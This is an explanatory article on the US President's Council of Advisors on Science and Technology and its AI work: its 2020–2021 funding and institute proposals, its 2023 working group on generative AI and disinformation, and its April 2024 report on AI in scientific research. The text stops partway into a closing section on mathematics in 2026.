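# Reports on artificial intelligence by the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology

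## The council and its 2020 and 2021 reports on the industries of the future

The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) is a group of scientists, engineers and executives from outside the federal government who advise the US president. Its reports of June 2020 and January 2021 discussed AI as one of several "industries of the future". In 2023 it formed a working group on generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code), and in April 2024 it published a report on AI in scientific research. In October 2026 the White House asked it for a report on the risks of AI.

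Each president sets up the council by executive order and chooses its members; the present council dates from 2026. According to PCAST's *Letter to the President on Future Opportunities for Science and Technology* (2025), it is the only body of outside advisers whose job is to recommend science and technology policy to the president and the White House. It is legally a federal advisory committee, so the public can see most of its meetings and papers, and its recommendations are not binding. The director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) usually co-chairs it.

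A few members draft each report, and the full council then votes on it in public. PCAST's *Summary of the Meeting* (2020) describes a typical example. On June 30, 2020, three subcommittees presented proposals by video after consulting research staff, agency officials and OSTP experts. The council adopted all the proposals at that meeting, which lasted less than four and a half hours.

PCAST's earlier work covered related subjects. It has reviewed federal computing research since 2005, including in *Designing a Digital Future* (2010), and it published *Big Data and Privacy* in 2014.

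PCAST's advice is not binding, so its influence is hard to trace. The government may take a step because PCAST recommended it or because officials had already decided to. It helps to check whether officials had already planned the step, whether the law or official document behind it cites PCAST, and whether funding followed on roughly the proposed scale. None of these checks is conclusive alone, since officials borrow ideas without credit and Congress funds programs for its own reasons.

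### The June 2020 report

"Industries of the future" was the first Trump administration's name for AI, quantum information science, advanced communications, advanced manufacturing and biotechnology. According to Schwarber (2020), in *PCAST Delivers Roadmap to Spur ‘Industries of the Future’*, Kelvin Droegemeier, who directed OSTP and chaired PCAST, asked for a report on these industries at the council's first meeting in late 2019. He promised the members that the report would not "sit on a shelf".

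The AI part came from a subcommittee led by Darío Gil, then director of IBM Research and later a government official. The other members were two professors, an executive from the chemical company Dow and a cancer researcher. The subcommittee's slides, PCAST's *Enhancing Multi-Sector Engagement in IotF Research and Innovation* (2020), also list Michael Kratsios, the government's chief technology officer, and Lynne Parker, both from OSTP, as subject experts. Because OSTP helped prepare the advice it would receive, agreement between PCAST and the White House is weak evidence that one persuaded the other.

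The subcommittee made seven recommendations on AI, the largest being a tenfold rise in federal research funding. In another, aimed at getting research into use, PCAST wanted agencies to work more closely with companies and create posts for visiting "AI Fellows-in-Residence", and universities and industry to try new forms of partnership.

PCAST grouped several proposals for shared facilities under the heading of national testbeds. The National Science Foundation (NSF), the main federal funder of basic research outside medicine, would set up at least one AI institute in every state, at a cost of $1 billion over five years, or about $4 million per state per year. Schwarber describes the proposal as building on six institutes that NSF had already planned. The institutes would form "National AI Consortia" and share data, computing power and good practice. Companies would pledge computing equipment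 to universities. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would curate large data sets for AI researchers, an idea close to the later National AI Research Resource.

The rest concerned joint research with allies, attracting foreign talent, education, and what PCAST called an AI maturity model. NIST would lead work on the model, which was to include a framework for assessing AI technology and standards for trustworthy systems, covering fairness, explainability, security, reproducibility and transparency. Gil's group linked this to "precision regulation", with industry helping to write the rules. PCAST also wanted some of the new research money to go to AI security, privacy and ethics. But the report was mainly about keeping the country ahead, and it treated safety as one research topic among many.

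Before the subcommittees presented their proposals in June, Kratsios listed the administration's existing AI and quantum programs, including new research centers at several agencies, and said he was confident that the recommendations would build on and complement them. According to Lewis-Burke Associates' *PCAST Issues Recommendations to Grow Research and Workforce Opportunities* (2020), Droegemeier told the council that many of the proposals were already under consideration for the 2022 budget.

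### The ten-billion-dollar ramp

PCAST put its main request in a small table. Federal spending on non-defense AI research would go from $1 billion in 2020 to $2 billion in 2022, $4 billion in 2024, $6 billion in 2026, $8 billion in 2028 and $10 billion in 2030. A tenfold rise over ten years means compound growth of about 26% a year. The growth is uneven, though. Spending doubles in the first two years and again in the next two, which takes about 41% a year, and by the end the same yearly addition of $1 billion amounts to only about 12%. (The minutes of the June meeting give the final target as $1 billion a year, which confuses the yearly addition with the total.)

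The sum looks less ambitious next to expected private spending. PCAST thought it reasonable to estimate that American companies would be spending more than $100 billion a year on AI research within five years, more than ten times what the federal government would spend in 2030.

The early funding levels in PCAST's plan were existing policy. PCAST marked them as consistent with the president's 2021 budget request. AIwire's *White House Releases New Federal AI and QIS Investment Numbers* (2020) reports that the White House had proposed $973.5 million for 2020, which is close to PCAST's starting figure of $1 billion. The $2 billion for 2022 matches President Trump's standing promise to double AI research spending by that year. PCAST's own contribution begins after 2022, so its influence has to be judged by spending in the later years.

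The government's accounts allow a comparison, with some arithmetic. A report to Congress by OSTP (2022) gives figures for the early years. The latest figures are in the *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026) from NITRD, the program that coordinates federal computing research and adds up its cost. NITRD's totals include military research, which PCAST's ramp excluded. According to GovWin's *AI R&D in the FY 2023 NITRD Budget Supplement* (2022), the 2023 edition was the first to count the Defense Department's AI research.

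Military spending therefore has to be subtracted. For 2024, NITRD lists $2,237 million for research mainly about AI, of which $682 million belongs to the Department of War (the renamed Defense Department) and its research agency DARPA. It also lists $1,674 million for the AI share of other computing programs, of which $124 million is military. That leaves about $3.1 billion in nonmilitary spending. The figures for 2025 and 2026 below are calculated the same way.

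| Fiscal year | PCAST's ramp ($ billion) | Non-defense AI research ($ billion) | Kind of figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1 | 1.4 | actual | OSTP |
| 2022 | 2 | 1.7 | request | OSTP |
| 2024 | 4 | 3.1 | actual | NITRD |
| 2025 | about 5 | 3.3 | estimate | NITRD |
| 2026 | 6 | 2.2 | request | NITRD |
| 2028 | 8 | | | |
| 2030 | 10 | | | |

Spending grew by about 21% a year from 2020 to 2024, starting from a higher base than PCAST had assumed, but it was still roughly a quarter below PCAST's target path in 2024 and a third below it in 2025. These figures exclude military spending. Including it would bring the 2024 total to $3.9 billion and could give the mistaken impression that the government had nearly met the target.

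Even the $3.1 billion is a generous count. Half of it is the AI share of programs with some other main purpose, including $980 million at NIH. When an agency reclassifies more of its data analysis as AI, the total rises without any new research.

The figure for 2026 is probably too low, because it is a request, and Congress gave the administration far more science money than it asked for. NSF received $8.75 billion against a request of $3.9 billion, according to the American Society of Mechanical Engineers' *Trump Administration FY 2027 Budget Request Reiterates Proposals for Research Cuts*. But if funding for AI research in 2026 only matched its 2025 level, it would reach little more than half of PCAST's $6 billion. Scientific American's *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* reported in 2026 that the administration had since promised more, and that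 Kratsios, by then OSTP's director, had warned that overall federal research funding would fall in 2027.

NSF came much closer to its target. PCAST suggested that it raise its AI spending from $487 million to $1 billion, enough for 1,000 more awards with no loss of quality. By NITRD's count, NSF spent about $825 million on AI in 2024 and an estimated $890 million in 2025. The 2026 budget request would have cut that to $517 million.

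In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, a separate advisory body, set a more ambitious target than PCAST's, at $32 billion for federal AI research. The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP, 2024), a policy group, complained that federal spending was still far below that target.

### The institutes PCAST designed

The June report also proposed a new kind of laboratory, the Industries of the Future Institute. Each institute would employ between several hundred and a few thousand researchers from government, universities and companies. The Department of Energy would choose the sites by competition and administer them, starting with one that applied AI to manufacturing and one that applied it to biotechnology. PCAST modeled the institutes on Bell Laboratories, the telephone company's research arm. The council argued that no single organization could any longer bear the risk of such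 open-ended research, so several would have to share it. Schwarber noted that the plan resembled the "Alpha Institutes" that Droegemeier had suggested in 2019.

A second report, published in January 2021, gave more detail on the institutes' design. The council had approved it unanimously on December 18, and PCAST's *Summary of the Public Meeting* (2020) describes the main features. Each institute would work where two or more of the five fields meet, a condition also in PCAST's slides for that meeting, *Industries of the Future Institutes* (2020). It would take research from basic science to products on the market. Theresa Mayer, who introduced the plan, said this needed something beyond existing research organizations, with little administration and the freedom to change direction quickly.

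Companies, universities, government laboratories and non-profit organizations would be core partners. Each institute would have its own small leadership team, and staff would move freely between the institute and their home employers. A national office would connect the institutes. PCAST thought a limited liability company was probably the best legal form, because it could take money from many sources and earn income. An institute could also add a charitable foundation. A master agreement would settle who owned inventions, so that the partners would not have to negotiate over each one. A neutral third party could look after complex data sets that the partners wanted to share but also protect.

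Several federal agencies would supply the initial funding, and the participating organizations would provide most of the money in the long run. This long-term reliance on the participants was the plan's weak point, because PCAST wanted them to fund basic research with uncertain returns, which it said individual companies had given up. Sharing the cost makes such research easier to fund, but it doesn't give any partner a reason to commit first. The later version also spread the initial funding across agencies, whereas the June version had put one department in charge. PCAST called the design preliminary guidance that funders "might consider".

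There is no sign that anyone built an Industries of the Future Institute. The report came out in the last weeks of the Trump administration, and the best evidence of what followed is OSTP's April 2022 account to Congress of federal work on the industries of the future. OSTP listed existing partnerships in manufacturing, computing, AI, quantum science, nanotechnology and biotechnology, but no such institute, and it did not mention PCAST.

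BioMADE, an institute for making products by biological means, is the item on OSTP's list most similar to the institutes PCAST proposed. The Defense Department created it in 2020 with $87 million, and companies, universities, non-profits and investors were to add $187 million. It combines two of PCAST's five fields, and most of its money comes from outside the federal government. But it belongs to Manufacturing USA, a network of public-private institutes that was running well before PCAST proposed its own.

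### The laws and programs that followed

Congress passed two relevant measures as parts of the defense authorization law for 2021. One, the Industries of the Future Act, required OSTP to produce plans for doubling spending on AI and quantum research by 2022 and for raising spending on all the industries of the future to $10 billion a year by 2025. PCAST's $10 billion figure was for AI alone and for 2030. A Senate committee had held a hearing on the industries of the future in January 2020, five months before PCAST voted.

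The 2022 budget request for AI and quantum research together was 63% above the 2019 level, well short of double, and the request for AI alone rose about 50%. On the larger goal, OSTP replied that investments already exceeded $10 billion a year, but it reached that total by counting all federal research in networking and information technology, plus quantum science and nanotechnology, and it acknowledged counting some projects twice. OSTP also set up a coordination council of officials, as the Act required, whose first job was to help write the report.

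The other measure, the National AI Initiative Act, created an office to coordinate federal AI work and required yearly budget figures for AI research, including the AI institutes, according to NITRD. Kratsios told PCAST in December 2020 that the bill would also write an existing committee of officials on AI into law. He presented the bills as the next stage of an agenda that began with a quantum research law in 2018 and continued with an executive order on AI. NITRD had begun the yearly budget count before the Act, starting with the 2020 budget, in response to that order.

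Judged by prior planning, PCAST gets little credit for the Act. Kratsios thanked the members at a meeting for their contributions to the industries of the future agenda, but that is a weaker acknowledgment than a citation in a law or a budget. The record on funding is mixed. Funding for non-defense AI research more than doubled between 2020 and 2024 but stayed well below the levels PCAST had proposed.

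NSF's AI institutes are arguably PCAST's clearest success, though a partial one. The program already existed when PCAST proposed expanding it. In December 2020 NSF's director, Sethuraman Panchanathan, told the council that there were seven institutes and listed "AI in all U.S. states" among the foundation's areas of work, which closely resembles what PCAST had proposed six months earlier. By April 2022 there were 18 institutes, all with industry partners. Funding stayed below the $1 billion over five years, or $200 million a year, that PCAST proposed. NITRD records $118.5 million from all contributing agencies in 2023 and $69 million in 2024, with a request for $72.3 million in 2025.

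The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 gave a legal basis to a new NSF directorate for turning research into practical technology. PCAST had urged a similar shift toward application and partnership with industry, but this is weak evidence that it influenced the directorate, because NSF had similar plans of its own. At the meeting where PCAST approved its proposed institutes, Panchanathan said that the NSF director's office had a new adviser on translation, innovation and partnerships, and that he wanted incubators like Bell Labs in every region. Congress funded the directorate in March 2022, months before it passed the Act, and OSTP called the directorate a key proposal of the Biden administration.

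In the *National Science Foundation* chapter of its 2025 budget, the White House asked for $900 million for the directorate, $236 million more than Congress had provided for 2023. It also asked for $205 million for Regional Innovation Engines, a program to build up technology industries in places that lack them. Both sums were large compared with the AI institutes' budget, but they covered many technologies besides AI. In September 2024, SCSP still described the CHIPS and Science Act as underfunded.

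## The 2023 working group on generative AI

PCAST returned to AI under President Biden in the spring of 2023, a few months after ChatGPT had brought generative AI to a mass audience. On April 4 the council met Biden privately to discuss the technology's opportunities and risks, according to *PCAST Briefs Biden on AI Risks and Opportunities* (Ambrose, 2023). In opening remarks reprinted by the Center for AI and Digital Policy, Biden mentioned bias and disinformation among the risks. On May 13 PCAST announced a working group on generative AI, which would consult experts during the year and make recommendations to the president.

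The group had nine members. Its co-leads were Laura Greene, chief scientist of the National High Magnetic Field Laboratory in Florida, and Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles. Four members worked for companies that sell AI or the chips it runs on: William Dally of Nvidia, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, Lisa Su of AMD and Phil Venables of Google Cloud. The other three were academics: Jon Levin, dean of Stanford's business school, Saul Perlmutter, a physicist at Berkeley, and William Press, a computer scientist and biologist at the University of Texas. The group's report, PCAST's *Supercharging Research* (2024), lists a tenth member, John Banovetz of the manufacturer 3M, who brought the number from industry to five of the ten.

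The announcement covered topics from drug design and programming to bias and breaches of privacy, but the group chose to begin with deception. According to the forum post *PCAST Working Group on Generative AI Invites Public Input*, the co-leads first wanted to know how to detect and counter AI-generated disinformation and "deepfakes" (realistic fake images, video or audio) without sacrificing free speech or the public's contact with elected officials. They said they might ask about other aspects of generative AI later.

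### The public session of May 2023

Six outside experts spoke to the full council on May 19, three about AI in science and three about its effects on society. PCAST's minutes, *Public Meeting of the President’s Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2023), summarize the talks but not the discussions that followed, so the talks are the main evidence of where the speakers disagreed.

Two of the scientists described how AI could speed up research. Anima Anandkumar, of Caltech and Nvidia, had trained a language model on the genomes of viruses and bacteria, then on the coronavirus variants from the pandemic's first year. The model then predicted later variants, including delta and omicron. Anandkumar's team had also built weather models that ran about 45,000 times faster than existing ones, which lets forecasters run many more scenarios and judge risks better. Demis Hassabis, who heads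 Google DeepMind, explained that its systems learn a model of a problem and use it to search only the promising options. The board game Go, for example, has about 10<sup>170</sup> possible positions, too many to try one by one. DeepMind had used a similar approach to predict the structures of about 200 million proteins.

Fei-Fei Li of Stanford was the third speaker on science, but spent much of the talk on society. Li reported that language models had raised the productivity of contact-center workers by 14% on average, with the least skilled gaining most. Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, was more worried about workers. He blamed much of the growth in American inequality since about 1980 on digital technology that automated people's tasks without creating new ones for them, and saw early signs that AI could do the same. Li's figure doesn't show whether workers will benefit, because a company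 whose staff work faster may employ fewer of them. Li also noted that industry increasingly dominated AI research and the hiring of talent, and Acemoglu worried about the power of big technology companies.

Acemoglu also disagreed with Hassabis about reliability. Hassabis had mentioned scores that show users how far to trust an answer. Acemoglu wanted such scores too, but said that existing language models could not produce them and that a score would mean little unless people knew where the information came from. Sendhil Mullainathan, of the University of Chicago, gave examples of the problem, saying that ChatGPT had cited nonexistent articles and invented a sexual harassment scandal about a law professor. Hassabis's best example, protein structure prediction, was a much easier case because a laboratory can check the predicted structure.

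The speakers proposed different remedies. Hassabis pointed to Google's published principles and its long record of work on ethics and safety. Mullainathan wanted research on how to evaluate generative models, and more innovators building useful things for the public, such as a program that cancels unwanted subscriptions. Acemoglu thought that the industry was heading in the wrong direction and that only a "significant regulatory shock" would turn it toward tools that add to workers' skills.

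Only Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell, spoke mainly about the working group's chosen subject. In her experiments, most people could not tell AI-written text from human writing, and they trusted false stories that contained quotations and specific details. She feared that people would eventually stop believing anything they read. Her team had also used an early language model to write letters about guns, health and schools, which they sent to members of Congress and 7,200 state legislators. Few replied, but the minutes give no reply rate for letters written by people, so the experiment as described shows that mass letters are easy to produce but not that they fool politicians. Kreps considered the existing safeguards insufficient, though she thought OpenAI, ChatGPT's developer, was doing as well as it could.

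### The questions to the public

The group invited written comments of up to five pages by August 1. PCAST asked how people could find trustworthy information and confirm that a recording came from its claimed source, and how to deal with people who used AI to manipulate others' beliefs. It also asked which technologies and policies could detect and counter AI-generated disinformation, how to stop AI-written messages from drowning out voters' letters to their representatives, and how to teach everyone to recognize fakes.

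Public Knowledge (2023), an advocacy group for open communications, pointed out in its comment that the US Constitution protects most disinformation as speech. The government therefore can't simply ban it, and a technical measure that works well against disinformation may also silence people who have done nothing wrong.

*Invitation for Public Input on Generative AI* (Tian, Curl and Huang, 2023) is the most technical of the comments described here and deals only with text. Edward Tian, who developed the AI-text detector GPTZero, wrote it with two researchers at Princeton and Oxford. They named five channels through which AI-written text could do harm: public consultations, social media, academic publications, sites such as Wikipedia that depend on volunteers, and online news, where fake "breaking news" could trick automated trading programs. Some channels are harder to protect than others.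 Social media posts are often too short for reliable detection, and people who write to Congress may have good reasons to stay anonymous. Tian, Curl and Huang also compared five ways of detecting AI-written text.

| Method | How it works | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reporting | Users label their posts as human, AI-generated or mixed | A simple first filter that law could enforce | Depends on honesty |
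| Output logs | AI companies store what their systems write and compare suspect text with it | Very reliable matches | Costly, intrusive and hard to impose on every tool |
| Watermarks | AI companies hide a statistical pattern in the text | Few false accusations | Miss open-source systems and paraphrased text |
| Trained classifiers | A program learns to tell AI writing from human writing | Work without a watermark | Make errors, especially as AI improves |
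| Account data | Platforms look for signs of a bot in a user's profile and history | Makes other methods more reliable | Hard to use on anonymous letters |

Tian, Curl and Huang recommended combining the methods, since each has different gaps. They acknowledged that logs take a lot of computing power and energy, and that readers who see too many warnings begin to ignore them. False accusations were already a problem in schools, and detectors were more likely to flag the work of people who were not native English speakers. Even a detector that wrongly flagged only one human text in a hundred would produce 10,000 false accusations for every million honest posts.

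Their policy options followed the steps a propagandist must take. When someone creates text, the most advanced AI services could verify users' identities and log outputs. When someone opens an account, a platform could require a phone number as well as an email address, and the government could require platforms to reduce the number of bots, as it had already made phone companies act against automated calls. When someone posts, the platform could offer a box to declare automated content, set a puzzle, or analyze typing patterns to confirm a person had written the text. When others read the post, the platform could label it and show it to fewer people if different detection methods agreed. If they disagreed, it could mark the post as disputed and let the writer appeal.

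The paper presented these measures as layers, none of them foolproof, that together would make deception harder. Its authors also had an interest in the outcome, because GPTZero was already building a tool that verified typing. The stricter versions would heavily burden honest users. For example, one option for checking that a person had typed a text was to watch them with a camera.

The Center for Democracy & Technology's *Comments to President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology Working Group* (2023) focused on elections and the danger of overreacting. The center, a digital rights group, praised a voluntary system that lets photographers attach to an image a tamper-resistant record of who made it, when and where, and any edits. But it opposed making such records compulsory, because that would suppress lawful pictures by people who didn't know about the tool, couldn't afford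 it or would be in danger if someone traced the image to them. The same objection applies to some of the identity checks that Tian, Curl and Huang suggested.

The Center for Democracy & Technology described existing tools for detecting AI-generated material as largely ineffective. It favored watermarks because they would identify much of the AI-generated material that people come across, even though a determined user could remove one from text with paraphrasing software. It also wanted independent testing of AI systems in high-risk settings and a review of how far existing laws on fraud, defamation and campaigning covered the harms. Only one in four official election websites used the government's protected ".gov" address, so the center suggested helping the rest switch to make them harder to imitate.

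Public Knowledge doubted that technology could solve the problem, because bad actors would not use voluntary labels and cropping or resaving an image could defeat some detectors. It wanted platforms to require labels on AI-generated material in paid advertising, including political advertising, but to keep some discretion over everything else, partly because people often mistake parody for fact. Its first recommendation was for the White House to support tax credits for local newspapers and the small businesses that advertise in them, on the theory that disinformation spreads where reliable local news has disappeared.

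### From disinformation to science

The administration began acting on deepfakes before the group had finished collecting comments. In July 2023, seven AI companies promised the White House they would develop watermarks or similar tools for sound and images, as the Center for Democracy & Technology noted. By September, fifteen companies had made voluntary commitments on AI safety, Biden said in *Remarks Prior to a Meeting With the President's Council of Advisers* (2023).

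Biden made those remarks in San Francisco on September 27, at the start of a second meeting with PCAST about AI. *Pool Reports of September 27, 2023* (Collins 2023) lists Greene, Tao and four other members of the eventual working group among the participants. The public description of the April meeting had been about opportunities and risks in general. This time Biden said, "as we just heard, AI has the potential to transform research", and promised executive action on AI that fall.

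On October 30, 2023, Biden issued Executive Order 14110, which gave federal agencies a long set of instructions on AI. His successor revoked it in January 2025. The order called for a PCAST report on how AI could help researchers work on large problems facing society and the world. According to PCAST, the report was also to cover the practices needed to use AI effectively and responsibly in research. The order assigned jobs, education, national security and the authenticity of images and video to other bodies.

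The order made the change of subject official, but the September meeting suggests that PCAST was already moving toward science. At the council's April 2024 meeting, Arati Prabhakar, who directed OSTP and co-chaired PCAST, recalled that the council had met the president in 2023 to discuss how AI was transforming research. She mentioned this just before describing the order, according to PCAST's *Public Meeting of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2024). The council may therefore have helped to shape its own assignment. Or the White House may simply have divided up the work, since the Commerce Department and its standards agency, NIST, were better placed to write technical guidance on fakes. NIST had launched its own public working group on the risks of generative AI.

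The group pursued its first question for a while, consulting experts including Hany Farid, a Berkeley professor known for work on detecting manipulated images, and Andy Parsons, who ran the Content Authenticity Initiative at Adobe. But PCAST left the authenticity of content out of its April 2024 report, except to recommend research, with scientific data in mind, on telling synthetic data from real data. By then the group was no longer working on the questions that the public comments on elections, newspapers and social media had addressed.

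PCAST appears never to have published advice on disinformation. The order (Federal Register, 2023) gave the Commerce Department 240 days to report on ways to authenticate, label and detect synthetic content, and another 180 days to turn the findings into guidance. In 2024, NIST published an overview of the technical methods, covering provenance records, watermarks and detectors.

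## The April 2024 report on AI in scientific research

PCAST published *Supercharging Research* on April 29, 2024, six months after President Biden requested it in Executive Order 14110. PCAST mainly argued that AI can remove some obstacles that make research slow and expensive. Experiments take time, people cannot examine every possible compound or theory, simulations need enormous computing power, and much data is too messy for older statistical methods. PCAST expected AI to propose promising solutions, speed up simulations and make sense of data such as ordinary text. It also thought science was well suited to managing AI's errors, because scientists already test claims by experiment and replication.

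The report covers seven fields: materials, computer chips, climate and weather, fundamental physics, social science, basic biology, and the uses of biology in farming and medicine. Much of it is forecast. One of the bolder forecasts is that by the 2040s AI might help physicists find a rare particle that leads to a theory uniting gravity with the other forces. *PCAST Backs Use of AI to Accelerate Scientific Research* (McKenzie, 2024) highlights a more cautious theme in the report, that AI should support human scientists and not replace them.

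### Two cases: materials and weather

Materials scientists would like better superconductors, which carry electricity with little or no loss. The practical ones are expensive, break easily and need extreme cooling. According to PCAST, nobody had ever designed one by prediction. Researchers found them by making and testing large numbers of combinations.

With AI, researchers start by collecting data on what known materials contain, how people made them and how they behave. A model learns patterns from this data and suggests new combinations. Other models estimate whether each suggestion would be stable and how well it would perform, such as how cold a superconductor would have to be to work. Researchers drop the candidates that are weak or impractical to manufacture, then make and test the rest, so they run fewer experiments that fail.

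In 2024, work on designing stable materials, the easier part of the problem, was well ahead of work on finding useful ones. Researchers at private companies had designed millions of new materials, and nearly half a million of these seemed stable enough to try growing in a laboratory. But a stable material can be useless, and PCAST was still looking to future systems to pick out the ones with a particular useful property.

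Weather forecasting is the report's clearest example of faster simulation. A conventional forecast covers the Earth with a grid of millions of points and calculates, step by step, how conditions at each point change. The main US model ran four times a day at a resolution of about 13 km. Climate simulations take much longer. The Department of Energy's most detailed model, with a resolution of 3 km, would need weeks on a supercomputer to simulate one possible version of the next ten years, so scientists could examine only a few of the ways the climate might develop.

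An AI model avoids most of this calculation by learning from past weather how conditions tend to change. The model that PCAST described could forecast a week of global weather in seconds, about as accurately as a conventional model. AI can also downscale a coarse climate simulation, adding local detail down to 1 km or less. Because each run takes little computation, scientists can generate hundreds or thousands of possible futures and estimate the chance of a dangerous storm or flood. PCAST imagined a website where people could enter their ZIP code and see the likely risks over the next fifty years.

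The AI forecasts had a resolution of 31 km, coarser than the conventional US model's, and they needed a conventional model to supply the starting conditions. PCAST therefore expected the two kinds of model to be used together, with the slower conventional models used to check the faster AI ones. It was less careful when it predicted that being caught off guard by extreme weather would "become a thing of the past", because a forecast helps only people who receive it and can act on it.

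### Shared AI resources

The first of PCAST's five findings was that many researchers lacked access to the most advanced models. Companies owned the largest models and often let only selected groups use them, which made it hard for others to check results or build on them. The cost of using the models and industry's much higher pay were also drawing talented people away from universities and government.

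PCAST warned that this could lead to an "AI monoculture", in which everyone depends on very few providers or model designs. Science does best when people approach the same problem in different ways. If researchers all rely on the same few models, they may miss better answers or leave whole lines of research unexplored. PCAST acknowledged some signs of improvement, including fairly capable models that anyone could download and small models that sometimes performed as well as the largest. The warning is somewhat more credible because members from Microsoft and Google, two of the big providers, helped to write it.

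PCAST recommended expanding the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a planned national supply of computing power, data and models, with staff to help researchers use them. A task force set up under the National AI Initiative Act published a plan for it in January 2023. According to PCAST, the task force estimated the federal cost at about $500 million a year for six years, in addition to in-kind contributions.

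A two-year pilot of NAIRR began on January 24, 2024. One part offered open access, and another, led by NIH and the Department of Energy, was for research that needed privacy and security. When PCAST wrote its report, Congress had not appropriated money specifically for NAIRR. Terence Tao, who co-led the working group, told the council that the pilot was running on donated resources, according to the minutes of its April 2024 meeting.

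PCAST wanted the government to expand the NAIRR pilot quickly to the size the task force had planned and to fund it in full, which was mainly a request to Congress. The National Security Commission on AI, the task force and members of Congress had all promoted NAIRR before PCAST did, so any later funding would be weak evidence of PCAST's influence.

Even a fully funded NAIRR would have been small beside the tens of billions of dollars that American industry was investing in AI research. PCAST saw particular promise in using NAIRR to develop smaller models that would be cheap to run but good enough for many kinds of research. Scientists would then depend less on the big companies without having to match their spending. PCAST also hoped that NAIRR would lead to larger projects, such as a model of an entire human cell on which researchers could test treatments.

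### Data, partnerships and responsible use

The second finding was that advanced research needs good data, much of which the federal government holds. Military satellite images could help predict wildfires, for example, and anonymized health records could help prevent medical errors. PCAST asked agencies to expand two existing programs that give approved researchers secure access, the National Secure Data Service Demonstration and the Federal Statistical Research Data Centers. It also wanted agencies that fund research, such as NIH and NSF, to enforce their rules on sharing the resulting data and to provide money for doing so. In suitable cases, researchers would also share AI models trained on that data.

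PCAST listed several ways to protect people's privacy. An agency can add a controlled amount of random noise to its data, so overall patterns remain but individuals are hard to identify. It can let researchers compute on encrypted data, or train a model at several sites without moving the records to one place. It can also release artificial data that imitates the real records. PCAST said none of these methods gives absolute protection. It also hoped AI would eventually do some of the slow work of cleaning and organizing government data.

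The third recommendation was about joint research by universities, companies and government laboratories, which was also a theme of PCAST's 2020 and 2021 reports. PCAST asked funding agencies to be more flexible about how they work with industry and which researchers they can support. Companies could contribute computing power, expertise and money, but the partners would first need to ensure that commercial aims fitted the public purpose and agree on who would own the results. This recommendation is the vaguest of the five, since PCAST suggested possible projects, such as public scientific databases and foundation models that combine several kinds of data, but set no budget and named no specific rule to change.

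In the fourth finding, PCAST warned that careless use of AI could damage a whole field, because scientists build on each other's results. A model may be biased, may fit its training data but fail on new cases, or may give an answer that nobody can reproduce. Artificial data that isn't properly labeled could also end up in later studies, which PCAST called "data pollution".

PCAST asked NSF and NIST to keep supporting research on how to measure accuracy, fairness and reproducibility. It also proposed that applicants for federal research funding submit a plan for responsible AI use. In the plan, they would assess risks such as bias, leaks of private information and harmful applications, and explain how people would supervise any automated process. They would also disclose the AI tools they used to create or process data. To limit paperwork, agencies would list the main risks and offer model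 solutions.

It is unclear how firmly PCAST wanted these plans. In its report, PCAST recommended that agencies "consider" requiring them, but in its slides for the April meeting, it said that agencies "should require" them.

The last finding was that people and AI work best together. PCAST considered AI good at finding patterns in huge data sets and doing repetitive tasks, and people better at strategy and at drawing conclusions from a few examples. It therefore asked funding agencies to encourage, but not require, experiments with new ways of working. A scientist might run laboratory equipment through an AI assistant, or a large group of volunteers might contribute to a project that used AI and stricter methods to check their work. Universities, funders and journals would also give more credit for work such as building a good data set or training a scientific AI system.

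### The meeting of April 23, 2024

The council discussed and approved the report in an hour-long public video meeting. Tao presented the examples, and Laura Greene, the other co-lead, presented the recommendations. The minutes record broad support and a few disagreements.

Frances Arnold, a co-chair of the council, asked how scientists could verify AI's results in materials science. Greene replied that people had to be involved at every step. She then said that nobody in her field, correlated electron materials, believed Google DeepMind's discoveries would help identify new materials. Her field studies materials, including many superconductors, whose electrons strongly affect one another.

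The presentation had opened with the example of predicted materials. The slide said that AI had already "predicted millions of new stable materials" that laboratories could make automatically, and it named room-temperature superconductors as a future goal. The report made a weaker claim, describing nearly half a million materials only as candidates that were likely to be stable. Greene's comment cast doubt on the example in the area where it had raised the highest hopes.

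The minutes do not give her colleagues' reasons. The report suggests one, since it treats predicting stability and predicting a useful property as separate problems, and superconductivity is especially hard to predict. Greene still saw a possible use for AI. She was considering interviewing researchers who had found new superconductors, or had good hunches about them, and then using AI to search the scientific literature for similar leads. Tao responded to the dispute by saying that laboratory experiments are the final arbiter. By that standard, the value of a long list of predictions depends on which of the materials people can make and find useful.

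Members also differed about how far AI could check itself. William Press had asked a language model to write a program for analyzing census data, and then asked how to check the program for bias. The model wrote another program to do so. Press thought AI tools could check their own work without a human's pride of ownership. Saul Perlmutter was more worried that the tools would leave people "armed but dangerous", able to produce something that looked like real analysis but answered the wrong question. Press's example doesn't remove that worry, because he already knew enough to ask about bias.

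Andrea Goldsmith of Princeton asked how researchers without much computing power would benefit. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft said that the NAIRR pilot gave priority to regions that lacked it. Goldsmith pointed out that writing applications to the pilot could be a barrier, and Tao suggested that pretrained scientific models would eventually reduce the need for computing time. William Dally of Nvidia called for immediate funding of NAIRR, warning that the United States could lose its lead in AI and noting that India planned to invest $1.2 billion in a national system. Nvidia stood to gain from such spending because it makes the chips these systems use. The council then accepted the report unanimously.

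### What the report left out

PCAST left out the subjects that the executive order had given to other bodies, including national security, jobs, the authenticity of images and video, intellectual property and criminal justice, but jobs and security were hard to avoid. PCAST suggested that the chip industry aim to design chips in a tenth of the working hours. It said that AI assistants would make designers more productive without replacing them, and would ease a shortage of trained people. The report didn't address whether the industry would still need as many designers after a tenfold gain. It also touched on security, because a system that designs useful proteins might also help someone design a toxin. PCAST called for screening and monitoring, and Horvitz told the council that OSTP, the National Security Council and NIST would be working on ways to screen orders for synthetic DNA.

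### The report and the mathematics of 2026

Progress in mathematics in 2026 tests two claims that PCAST and its members made in April 2024. PCAST held that AI should assist scientists, not replace them. Tao told the council that AI needed to work alongside strict methods of checking, such as formal verification. In this method, someone writes a proof in a language, such as Lean, that is exact enough for a computer to check every step.

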